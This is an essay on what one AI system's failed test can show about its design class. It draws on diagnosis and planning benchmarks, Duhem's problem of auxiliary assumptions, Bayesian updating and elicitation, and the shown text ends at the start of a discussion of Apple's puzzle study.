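# What the failure of one AI system shows about the design it belongs to

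## What are a configuration, a design class and a failure?

People often judge the design of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by the failure of one example. A chatbot makes mistakes in a schedule, and a reviewer concludes that language models cannot plan. An image classifier mislabels a photograph taken in snow, and a critic concludes that neural networks cannot generalise beyond their training data. Both people observed one system on particular occasions and drew a conclusion about every system of the same design, including those nobody has built yet. Engineers who misjudge a design can abandon work that would have succeeded or keep building systems that share a fault.

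One configuration's low score on diagnosis doesn't show that AI cannot diagnose, because other configurations can score much higher. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) gave language models (programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word) the records of patients arriving at an emergency department and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 34.5% when given only the question and the patient's details, without worked examples or tools. The same model averaged 57% after the researchers trained it further on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored 74% without worked examples or tools.

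Real headlines are similar to the invented one. *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) covered a study of 21 models, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). The study used the models as sold, with web search disabled and any optional reasoning setting left off. The 80% figure applies to one stage of the work, listing the conditions that might explain a patient's first symptoms.

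### From one run to learning in general

Between one wrong answer and a statement about AI lie several levels, and a failure can belong to any of them.

| Level | What it covers | In the emergency test |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One attempt at one task | Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer for one patient |
| Configuration | One fully specified system: trained weights, settings, prompt, tools and surrounding software | Qwen2.5-1.5B with that exact prompt and no tools |
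| Trained model | The weights, which many configurations can share | Qwen2.5-1.5B under any prompt |
| Training recipe | The data, objective, optimiser and schedule that produced the weights | Alibaba's recipe, with or without further training on emergency cases |
| Architecture | The fixed structure of the network | The transformer, which most current language models use |
| Learning from data | Every system that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules | All the models in the test |

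The weights are the numbers by which a neural network multiplies the signals passing through it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 1.5 billion of them. Training means adjusting them to improve the network's performance on a measure called the objective. The optimiser is the procedure that makes the adjustments, and the schedule sets how large they are and how long they continue.

Chance affects the levels at the bottom of the table. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* reports that three chatbots named the right condition in 60%, 80% and 87% of 15 cases, but warns against reading these figures as stable accuracy because each chatbot was given each case only once. Training also involves random choices,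 such as the order of the training examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Zhang and colleagues trained every model with five seeds, and Llama-3.2-3B's diagnosis scores averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The same training recipe can therefore produce many different models, some of which perform worse by chance.

A product's name does not identify a single configuration either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Companies also add hidden instructions, filters and search tools around the model. Systems that act over many steps have a harness as well, which is the software that gives the model its context, runs its actions and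 determines when it stops. A score for the whole system need not apply to the model alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that leaderboards rank complete systems much more reliably than the underlying models.

The change that fixes a fault sometimes shows the level at which the fault lies. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested models on emergency diagnoses. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut the number of conditions that GPT-5.5 proposed per patient from 3.4 to 2.2, but the overall scores of the models given examples stayed at about 0.3 out of 1. Models with further training named exactly the right set of diagnoses for 32% to 36% of patients, compared with under 4% for any model that had neither examples nor further training. Changing the training recipe fixed much of what changing the prompt had not, so the failure lies above the level of the configuration,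 and these results give no reason to blame the architecture.

An architecture limits what a network can compute, whatever its weights, and makes some of those computations easier to learn than others. A task is expressible if some setting of the weights would perform it, and learnable if a realistic training recipe would lead the network to such a setting. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe convolutional networks, an architecture for images that applies the same feature detectors at every position. Once such a network learns to spot an edge in one corner, it can spot edges everywhere. A network without this built-in sharing could hold equally good detectors at every position, so the task is expressible for it too, but it has to learn each detector separately and may never see enough examples to do so. Varma (2014), in *The subjective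 meaning of cognitive architecture*, repeats a comparison from the vision scientist David Marr. Base 10 and base 2 can both write every whole number, but in base 10 it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and harder to check whether it is a power of two, while in base 2 the reverse is true.

### One system, many classes

A design class is the set of all systems, built or not, that share a stated design feature. The feature can come from any level of the table, so every system belongs to many classes at once. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a transformer, a language model, a neural network, a model with fewer than two billion weights, and a model further trained to follow instructions. The claim that its design is flawed is meaningful only if it specifies which of these is meant by "design".

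The emergency test supports different conclusions for different classes. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models with one to eight billion weights. Given only the question, the models had diagnosis scores from 34.5% to 61%. The best score after further training was 69%, still below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is fair evidence that models of this size, adapted by these methods, lag behind a strong commercial model at diagnosis, but not that language models in general do badly, since the commercial model is also a language model.

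The boundaries of a class matter just as much when a system succeeds. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, a system built around language models, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard published cases. That result counts against the claim that AI cannot diagnose, but not against the claim that a language model on its own cannot diagnose such cases, because the orchestrator is outside that class.

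### Four claims

Once the class has a name, "this design fails" can still stand for four claims:

- The configuration claim: this configuration failed.
- The prevalence claim: most members of the class fail.
- The feasibility claim: nobody can train a member of the class to succeed at feasible cost.
- The impossibility claim: no member of the class could succeed with any weights.

To support the configuration claim, a tester needs repeated runs, a record of the exact version and settings, and a scoring rule that marks correct answers as correct. Even this modest claim is easy to get wrong, as the single-run rash study and the shifting versions of GPT-4 show.

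The prevalence claim needs a sample drawn from a population. A design class includes systems that nobody has built and no survey can cover, so "most" makes sense only for a stated group, such as the models on sale in a given year. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models from five developers, which gives good evidence about off-the-shelf models of that period with optional reasoning turned off. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (2026) reports that models given no worked examples did poorly at classifying orthopaedic cases (one was right on 26% of the English notes), and it explicitly cautions against extending this result to language models in clinical work generally.

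Researchers who make the feasibility claim deny that the task is learnable. To support the claim, they must have made serious attempts with varied data, objectives and sizes, and must have some reason to expect the next attempt to fail too. They must also state what cost they count as feasible, because a task that is beyond a hospital's budget may be routine for a large company.

The impossibility claim is that the task is not expressible, meaning that no setting of the weights performs it. Testing can't establish this because nobody can try every setting of a billion weights, so the claim needs a mathematical proof that covers all of them.

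If the impossibility claim holds, the feasibility claim holds too, and every system that anyone has built at feasible cost fails. The reverse inferences do not hold. A single member of the class that performs the task refutes the impossibility claim, and also refutes the feasibility claim if its training cost was within the stated limit. It does not refute the other two claims. Michaelov and colleagues accordingly accept that even a commercial product with undisclosed workings can serve as an existence proof, although they think it a poor basis for general conclusions about language models.

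### The case of "language models can't plan"

Linguists call sentences such as "tigers have stripes" generics. They attribute a property to a kind without specifying how many of its members have it, so an albino tiger without stripes does not make the sentence false. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people accept generics on little evidence but draw strong conclusions from them. Statements about AI often take this form, and a speaker can switch to it within a few lines. In a press release from Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group behind the 21-model study, the study's corresponding author, Marc Succi, refers to "off-the-shelf large language models" and, in the next sentence, to an art that "AI cannot currently replicate".

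The best-known example concerns planning, which in computer science means finding a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sums up several kinds of evidence with the words "can't plan". Only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote could run without error and reach the goal, and other models also did badly, which bears on configurations and on prevalence. Further training on planning problems had made little difference, which bears on feasibility. Kambhampati and colleagues also argued from principle that a system which takes the same time over every word cannot be reasoning properly on its own, since hard problems need more time than easy ones. That argument comes close to an impossibility claim.

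*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) later tested language models on 360 new tasks, without tools, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. These results don't change GPT-4's poor scores, but they make the prevalence claim out of date for the strongest models and show that the feasibility claim is false for tasks of this kind.

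The argument from principle is harder to settle, because it depends on how the class is defined. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, sometimes using its whole allowance of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its total working time can grow with the problem even if each token takes equally long. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this reply and objected that step-by-step text changes the prompt or the training. The new results refute the argument's conclusion if the class is all language models, but they don't bear on the argument if the class is only language models that answer without writing out intermediate reasoning. The answer also depends on what "plan" means, since, as Corrêa and colleagues note, there is still no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid or that the model will find a plan whenever one exists.

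*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) uses both "can" and "only if" to describe configurations, since the improvement it reports comes from a new way of prompting, with no outside program to check the plans. *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026) still claims without qualification that standard models "fail reliably" on block-stacking puzzles beyond a few blocks, citing papers from 2023 and 2024. By then, GPT-5 had solved 21 of 45 such puzzles in a set that included far larger ones.

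### What counts as failing

"Failed" also needs a careful definition. The usual evidence is a low score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and that rule can affect the result more than the system does. Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model gave every correct option and no incorrect one. By this rule, failure rates for the early list of possible conditions often exceeded 80%, while average accuracy over all stages of the same cases was between 81% and 90%. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed only 29.4% of them when the marking also required the necessary questions and clinical steps. The higher figure is relevant to a hospital that wants a second opinion on a finished file, but the lower is the better guide for one that wants to hand over the whole consultation.

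In systems that work through a harness, a low score may also reflect runs that never produced an answer. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates failing to solve a task from ending abnormally or submitting nothing that a grader can score.

Unreliable success is a different fault from a low score. Suppose a system solves a problem on 70% of its runs, each independent of the others. In three runs, it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and all three times with probability 0.7³, or 34%. One tester can therefore correctly report that the system solves the problem, and another that it cannot be trusted with it. A single success refutes the impossibility claim, but the 34% may be what matters when deciding whether to use the system.

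Neither measure closely tracks harm. In a second task, Zhang and colleagues had models sort patients by urgency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 82.5%, under a rule that also accepted answers one level too urgent. Yet it rated all 33 patients in most immediate danger as less urgent than they were, 30 by one level and three by two. A small model with further training rated eight of the 33 correctly. These are too few cases for a firm comparison, but they show that a high average score can hide failures on the most urgent patients. In a working emergency department, rather than a test, the same mistake could delay treatment, or a nurse could catch it within a minute, so the harm also depends on the people and procedures around the system. One harmful act in use proves that the deployed system can act that way under some conditions, but finding out how often it does so requires also counting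 the cases that went well.

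## Does one failed test count against anything beyond the system tested?

If a test was marked correctly, a failure shows something about the system tested. It is harder to say what the failure shows about the design it shares with other systems. Physicists have long faced a version of this problem. They derive a prediction from a large theory and many smaller assumptions, and when an experiment contradicts the prediction, they must decide which of these to give up.

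### From a false prediction to a false theory

Philosophers associate the simplest account of refutation with Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule something out and that scientists test it by looking for what it rules out. With T for the theory and O for an observation that it predicts, the argument runs:

> If T, then O.
>
> Not O.
>
> Therefore, not T.

Logicians call this form modus tollens. It is valid, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. The trouble lies in the first premise, because a theory rarely predicts anything on its own. Doerig and colleagues set out a corrected version, which they trace to the French physicist Pierre Duhem in 1906:

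Suppose a theory T and assumptions A1 through An together imply an outcome O. If O does not occur, at least one of T and the assumptions is false, but the failed test alone does not show which.

A1 to An are auxiliary assumptions, meaning everything besides the theory that must be true for the prediction to follow. The false prediction proves that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

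Popper writes in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a false prediction falsifies the whole system of statements behind it, without showing which statement is false (quoted in the blog post *Karl Popper on logic of falsification*, Matt 2010). He exempts any statement that the prediction does not depend on. This exception is useful in testing AI because if a language model fails a test that involved no harness, a harness can be ruled out as the cause.

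Duhem gives an example from optics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. F. E. Neumann had claimed that polarised light vibrates in a particular direction, and Otto Wiener tried to disprove this. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, so he rejected Neumann's claim. But his prediction also relied on other parts of the optics of the time, including the assumption that the brightness of light at a point measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration there. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's claim if they took brightness to measure potential energy instead.

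Some critics of neural networks reason as Wiener did. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image, and these critics conclude that this refutes neural networks as models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues conclude instead that present networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust, and that researchers should look for it. They are right that the failure doesn't refute neural networks as a class, since the networks that failed are only part of it. But they assume that some network could have the missing mechanism, and the failure gives no evidence for that either.

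### What a benchmark prediction assumes

A benchmark prediction depends on auxiliaries as much as Wiener's did. In the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. Suppose a tester had wanted to check whether language models can plan, in the sense that at least one of them can, and had access only to GPT-3.5. The claim predicts that GPT-3.5 will solve some of the tasks only if all of the following hold:

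- A1: If any language model can plan, GPT-3.5 can.
- A2: The tasks have solutions.
- A3: The prompt states the rules and the goal clearly enough for a capable model to use them.
- A4: The limit on the length of the answer leaves room for a full plan.
- A5: The failures don't come from the random choice of words on those particular runs.
- A6: The company that runs the model supplied the version that the tester named.
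- A7: The validation program accepts every correct plan.

A claim about GPT-3.5 alone depends on A2 to A7. Extending the claim to the class also requires A1, which is much harder to check than the others. The tester could have checked A2, and to some extent A7, by running a conventional planning program on the same tasks, since any plan the program finds and the validator accepts proves that the task has a solution. The best conventional program solved most of the tasks. But nobody could have checked A1 in a similar way before stronger models existed.

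GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved more than half of the same tasks, so the claim about the class was true and at least one of the auxiliary assumptions was false. Bad luck on individual runs does not credibly explain 360 failures out of 360. The false assumption is most likely A1, which would mean that GPT-3.5 could not solve these tasks although other members of its class could.

Testers often take assumptions of this kind on trust. Duhem noticed the same thing in biology, where a physiologist who reads a thermometer relies on the physics behind it and so, in effect, treats physicists as infallible. A tester who downloads a benchmark relies in the same way on the people who wrote its questions and answer key.

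### How many assumptions are open to blame?

Philosophers often refer to the "Duhem-Quine thesis", named after Duhem and the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine. Gillies (1995) argues in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that the label treats two different claims as one. Duhem limited his to physics. He thought a physiologist could test some ideas directly, for example by cutting a nerve root and seeing whether the animal loses movement or feeling. In 1951, Quine extended the claim to all statements, including those of mathematics and logic.

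Duhem and Quine also disagreed about how much each experiment tests. Duhem thought it tests a limited group of hypotheses, while Quine thought it tests the whole of science and that anyone can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Gillies finds Quine's view implausible on this point, since astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus needed many assumptions, but not that bees make honey from nectar. Gillies agrees with Quine, however, that a conflict with observation might one day lead people to revise mathematics or logic.

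If Quine is right about the size of the group, a defender of an AI design can always find something else to blame for a failed test, whereas on Duhem's view the suspects form a list, like A1 to A7, that a tester can work through. The planning example favours Duhem, because explaining why GPT-3.5 scored zero did not require re-examining the whole of computer science.

Checking the list is also easier in AI than it was for Duhem's physicists. Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from the outside, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. An engineer can work like the watchmaker on some parts of a test, by changing the prompt, replacing the scoring program or running the model again. The weights are harder to examine, because an engineer who suspects that GPT-3.5 can't plan cannot simply take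 out the part responsible for planning and inspect it.

Even a short list leaves room for a defender to blame the wrong item. Grünbaum's *The Duhemian Argument* (1960) objects to the idea that logic always lets a defender save a hypothesis by blaming something else. The defender needs a revised set of auxiliary assumptions that, together with the hypothesis, yields what the experimenter observed. Grünbaum points out that logic does not guarantee that a nontrivial set exists, so the defender must produce one in each case. Poincaré did so for Neumann's claim. Duhem was less careful when he expressed confidence that physicists, if they had cared to, could have built a particle theory of light that agreed with an experiment widely thought to have refuted such theories.

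Gillies describes two episodes from astronomy that show why the demand is reasonable. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were no further planets, and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction. Its closest point to the Sun was shifting by about 41 seconds of arc per century (less than an eightieth of a degree) more than the theory allowed. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's, later gave an extra shift of about 43 seconds, within the measurement's margin of error.

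The two discrepancies looked alike, but an auxiliary assumption was wrong in one case and the theory was wrong in the other. Astronomers could tell them apart only because Le Verrier's excuses were specific enough to check. The same standard applies to blaming a language model's failure on an unclear prompt. This excuse implies that the same model will do better with a clear prompt, and until someone tests that, an unclear prompt is only a possible explanation.

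### Good sense and rival designs

Duhem wrote that where logic leaves the choice open, scientists rely on "good sense", a kind of judgement that follows no strict rule but does not let them believe whatever they like. A physicist can still judge badly, either by hastily abandoning a large and successful theory when a small correction would have been enough, or by stubbornly repairing a failing theory again and again.

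Duhem's example of stubbornness was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Biot gave it up after Léon Foucault measured both speeds and found the opposite. He could have kept the theory without contradiction by changing yet another auxiliary assumption, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

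Good sense is a weak method for settling disputes because, as Duhem admitted, it is vague and both sides usually claim to have it. Gillies accepts the idea but treats it as a starting point for further analysis. He notes that Duhem's own judgement in physics was poor, since Duhem rejected atomism, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's relativity. An expert's feeling that a failure is "fundamental", or "just a prompting problem", therefore needs to be backed by reasons that other people can check.

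Many physicists took Foucault's measurement to prove that light is a wave. Duhem replied that refuting one theory establishes its rival only if there are no other possibilities, and a physicist can never be sure of having thought of them all. Similarly, a neural network's failure is not evidence that a system of hand-written rules would succeed, so that system has to be tested too. In the planning test, the best conventional program far outperformed GPT-3.5, which was a good reason to prefer the program to that model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved more tasks than the program did.

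### Why a success can prove more than a failure

So far T has stood for a single claim, but claims about a design class differ in how many of its members they cover. One result can settle some of these claims but not others.

| Claim about the class | If one member succeeds | If one member fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every member can do the task | The claim may still be true | The claim is false |
| Some member can do the task | The claim is true | The claim may still be true |
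| No member can do the task | The claim is false | The claim may still be true |

One system's failure disproves only the claim that every system of its design can do the task. That claim is already false for almost any design and any task, because almost every design includes untrained networks with random weights. People who say that language models can plan mean that some of them can. No number of failures disproves that by logic alone, because the next model might succeed, though a single success would disprove the claim that no language model can plan.

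The table assumes that the tester has correctly identified the success or failure. Identifying a success also requires auxiliary assumptions, namely that the answers were not in the training data, that no person or outside program supplied them, and that the marking did not accept wrong ones. Luck must also be an implausible explanation. A system that guesses will get a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but it will almost never produce a valid plan dozens of steps long by chance.

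Still, we usually need fewer auxiliaries to draw a conclusion from a success than from a failure. A model that solves a problem despite a confusing prompt and a tight length limit has still solved it, so A3 and A4 aren't needed. A1 isn't needed either, because the claim that some member can do the task doesn't require this member to be typical or especially strong. A well-checked success by a single commercial product can therefore overturn a general claim that years of failures seemed to support.

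In 2022 Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman applied the same reasoning to language models as learners, in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*. Linguists disagree about whether children need inborn knowledge of grammar to learn a language. If a network without that knowledge learns the grammar from the kind and amount of language a child receives, the knowledge is not necessary. A network's failure is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is necessary, because the network may lack other things children have, such as sight and conversation, or its training method may be unsuitable. Success is informative only if the network had no advantage over the child, but commercial language models train on far more language than any child hears.

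### How far confidence should fall

A failure can be evidence against a claim without refuting it. If ten strong models fail at a task, it would be unreasonable to stay as confident as before that some model can do it, and a single failure should have some effect too. Bayesians try to calculate this effect. They treat a person's confidence in a statement as a probability and use Bayes' theorem to adjust it when a result comes in. They multiply the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the result if that possibility were true, then rescale the products so that they add up to one.

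In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this to an episode from nineteenth-century astronomy. The Moon's motion appeared to be speeding up, and Laplace had calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for this. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, which turned the same observation into evidence against the theory. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too weak to matter.

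Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave the theory, H, a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary, A, a probability of 0.6, and that the two were independent. If both were true, the observation could not occur. If the auxiliary was false, the observation was 50 times as probable as it was if the auxiliary was true and the theory false. Multiplying through gives these weights:

- H true, A false: 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 18
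- H false, A false: 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 2
- H false, A true: 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06

The weights add up to 20.06, so the theory's new probability is 18 / 20.06, or 0.897, which is almost unchanged. The auxiliary's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003, as Mayo (1996) reports in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used similar numbers in their own example and presented the method as a solution to Duhem's problem.

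Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) shows that the theory survived mainly because of the factor of 50, and much less because it started out more probable than the auxiliary. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory still drops only to 0.56, while the auxiliary drops to 0.067. The factor is so large because hardly any rival theory could explain the Moon's motion either. A theory has no such protection when its rivals easily explain the awkward result. Dorling's example was Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have led people to expect, and Marx's theory became less probable as a result.

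A failed AI test is closer to Marx's case than to Newton's. The rival to "this class can do the task" is "this class cannot do the task", and if the rival is true, failure is certain. A defender of the design therefore can't argue that the result is equally puzzling on every view, and can only question the test.

### Strevens's formula

In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*. Suppose that the failure does just one thing, which is to rule out the possibility that H and A are both true. Write P(H) for the probability of H, and P(A|H) for the probability of A if H is true. Then:

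> New P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A|H)) / (1 − P(A|H) × P(H))

The numerator is the probability left to H after removing the cases in which the auxiliary A is also true. The denominator is the total probability left, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again. H's probability falls more if A was nearly certain before the test, and falls by a smaller proportion if H was nearly certain. The formula uses only two numbers, and neither is the probability of the result given any hypothesis.

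Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is a far stronger assumption than it looks. A real result usually carries more information than "H and A are not both true". Bayes' theorem implies that the formula gives the correct new probability only if the failure is exactly as probable when H is true and A is false as when H is false. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim. He intended the formula to isolate the part of the change that comes from refuting H and A together, and left any other effect of the evidence to a separate calculation. On that reading, the two sides can agree about the mathematics, and the size of the other effect in a particular case is still to be settled.

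### A worked example

Let H be "the class can do the task" and A be "this was a fair test of the class". A fair test of the class is one that this system would pass if any member of the class could do the task, so A combines all seven of the assumptions in the planning example. Suppose that H and A are independent and that P(H) is 0.7. The probability of failure depends on which of them is true:

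- If the class can do the task and the test was fair, it is 0.
- If the class can do the task and the test was unfair, it is 0.9, because a system sometimes passes even an unfair test.
- If the class cannot do the task, it is 1.

Take a test with an even chance of being fair, so that P(A) is 0.5. The second possibility has a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315 and the third has a weight of 0.3, which makes 0.615 in all. The new probability of H is 0.315 / 0.615, or 0.51. The cases in which the test was fair and the system failed are those in which the class cannot do the task, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the new probability of A is 0.15 / 0.615, or 0.24. The same steps with other values of P(A) give:

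| P(A) before the test | P(H) after the failure | P(H) by Strevens's formula | P(A) after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The prior opinion of the class and the failure are the same in every row, but the verdicts range from slight doubt to near-rejection. They differ only because of how well the tester had secured the test beforehand. When P(A) is 0.5, the failure leaves about an even chance that the class can do the task, but when P(A) is 0.9, it is a strong reason to think that the class cannot.

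Suppose someone later establishes whether the test was fair. If it was unfair, the probability of H goes back up to 0.68, whatever the initial P(A), so people have learned almost nothing about the class from the failure. If it was fair, the probability of H drops to zero. Zero is too strict for real tests, because even a capable system sometimes fails by chance. Allowing a 5% chance of such a failure on a fair test raises the result in the bottom row from 0.17 to 0.24.

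The kind of unfairness matters as well as its probability. Suppose the suspected fault is a handful of wrong answers in the key, which would make a capable system fail only 20% of the time instead of 90%. With P(A) at 0.5, the failure now lowers the probability of H to 0.19 instead of 0.51. Strevens's formula still gives 0.54 because it leaves out how well the fault explains the failure, and the difference that Fitelson and Waterman pointed to is large here. A defender of a design therefore has to find a fault in the test serious enough to have caused the failure.

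### Where the probability of a fair test comes from

It is hard to be 90% sure that a test was fair, because all the assumptions behind it must be true. If there are seven independent assumptions and each has a 91% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only about 50%. To raise that to 90%, each must have about a 98.5% chance of being true. Testers who are fairly confident about every part of a benchmark may therefore still have little basis for judging the class of systems.

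The figure also depends on which class is being judged. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis in at least 70% of the emergency cases that Zhang and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 34.5%, fails. It is reasonably representative of models with under two billion weights and no further training on such cases, so P(A) for that class might be as high as 0.9, but it represents language models in general poorly, so P(A) for them might be 0.1. If P(H) starts at 0.7 for both classes, one failure lowers it to 0.17 for the small models and to 0.65 for language models in general. In practice the gap should be wider, because the larger class includes the smaller one and so is at least as likely to contain a system that succeeds. It does contain one, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74%.

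Mayo rejects the Bayesian treatment as a solution to Duhem's problem. In her view, it reconstructs a verdict from what people already believed without justifying those beliefs. If an astronomer had swapped all of Dorling's numbers for the theory and the auxiliary, the same calculation would have led them to reject Newton's theory. Dorling's later results do not resolve this objection, because he swapped only the starting probabilities and kept the assumption that few rivals could explain the observation.

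Mayo argues instead that a failed prediction counts against a theory only after scientists have ruled out an error in the auxiliaries, using tests that would probably have found one. She also distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary is false from lacking evidence that it is true. The worked example blurs that distinction. When P(A) starts at 0.5, the failure lowers it to 0.24, as though someone had found a defect in the test, although nobody has looked for one. Mayo would say that the tester has no grounds yet for blaming either the class or the test.

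The two approaches disagree more about the test than about the class. A probability of 0.51 for H barely favors it, and a Bayesian who obtained it would also want to investigate further. But Mayo is right that 0.24 does not justify telling a benchmark's makers that their test is faulty. Her objection also applies to anyone who picks a value for P(A) to suit a conclusion. The calculation is useful only when that value is based on checks that other people can repeat, such as running a conventional planner to confirm that the tasks have solutions, repeating the runs, and recording the exact version of the model. The main check on A1, the assumption that this system represents its class, is to test other members of the class.

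These checks are best made before the result is known. After a failure, people who like the design have more motive to look for faults in the test than people who dislike it. Duhem warned that vanity leads physicists to be too easy on their own theories and too hard on other people's. A company that tests its own model alongside a competitor's faces the same temptation, which is easier to resist if the company has already published its assumptions and the evidence for each.

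## Did the test show the best the design could do?

A low score is strong evidence against a design only if the tested system did about as well as it could and other systems of the same design would have done no better. The first condition may fail because the prompt or answer format lowered the score, and the second because the tester chose a weak or outdated model.

Let S(w, e) be the score of model w when a tester uses method e, which covers the prompt, the settings, the tools and any further training. Researchers call the effort that goes into choosing e "elicitation", because its purpose is to draw out whatever the model can do. If a tester gives model w₀ a test by method e₀, and D is the design class, then:

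> S(w₀, e₀) ≤ best score of w₀ by any permitted method ≤ best score of any model in D by any permitted method

Unless it comes from leaked answers or luck, a test score sets a lower limit on what the model and its class can do, but no upper limit. Any definition of what a model can do must also restrict the help testers may give in the prompt, because if they could include the answer, every model would count as able to do every task.

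### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows or is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced these terms in the 1960s. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar of the language.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), arguing that people and machines should face the same constraints when researchers compare them. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes give confident labels to pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can reply that the picture shows nothing. People who were made to choose from such a list often picked the machine's label, so part of the apparent difference between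 human and machine vision came from the rules of the test.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reported a similar effect in language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). Task demands are difficulties that come from the test rather than from the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is grammatical must understand the question as well as the grammar. A tester can remove that demand by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models did worse on the more demanding tests, and the difference was largest for models with fewer weights and less training data. A large model that passes a test a small one fails may therefore have more of the ability being measured, handle the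 test's added demands better, or both.

An easier test format isn't always fairer. A model may assign a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one only because its words occur together more often. Knowledge that shows up only in probabilities is also no use to a hospital that needs written answers. The hospital should judge a product by its performance under working conditions, but someone judging the whole design needs to know about its competence.

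A better prompt can matter as much as a better model. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, had two Google models multiply 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. In one prompt, they told the cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, with a label such as x³ marking each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. A test of Flash with only the ordinary prompt would therefore have understated what it could do.

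### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about elicitation began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help and never a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
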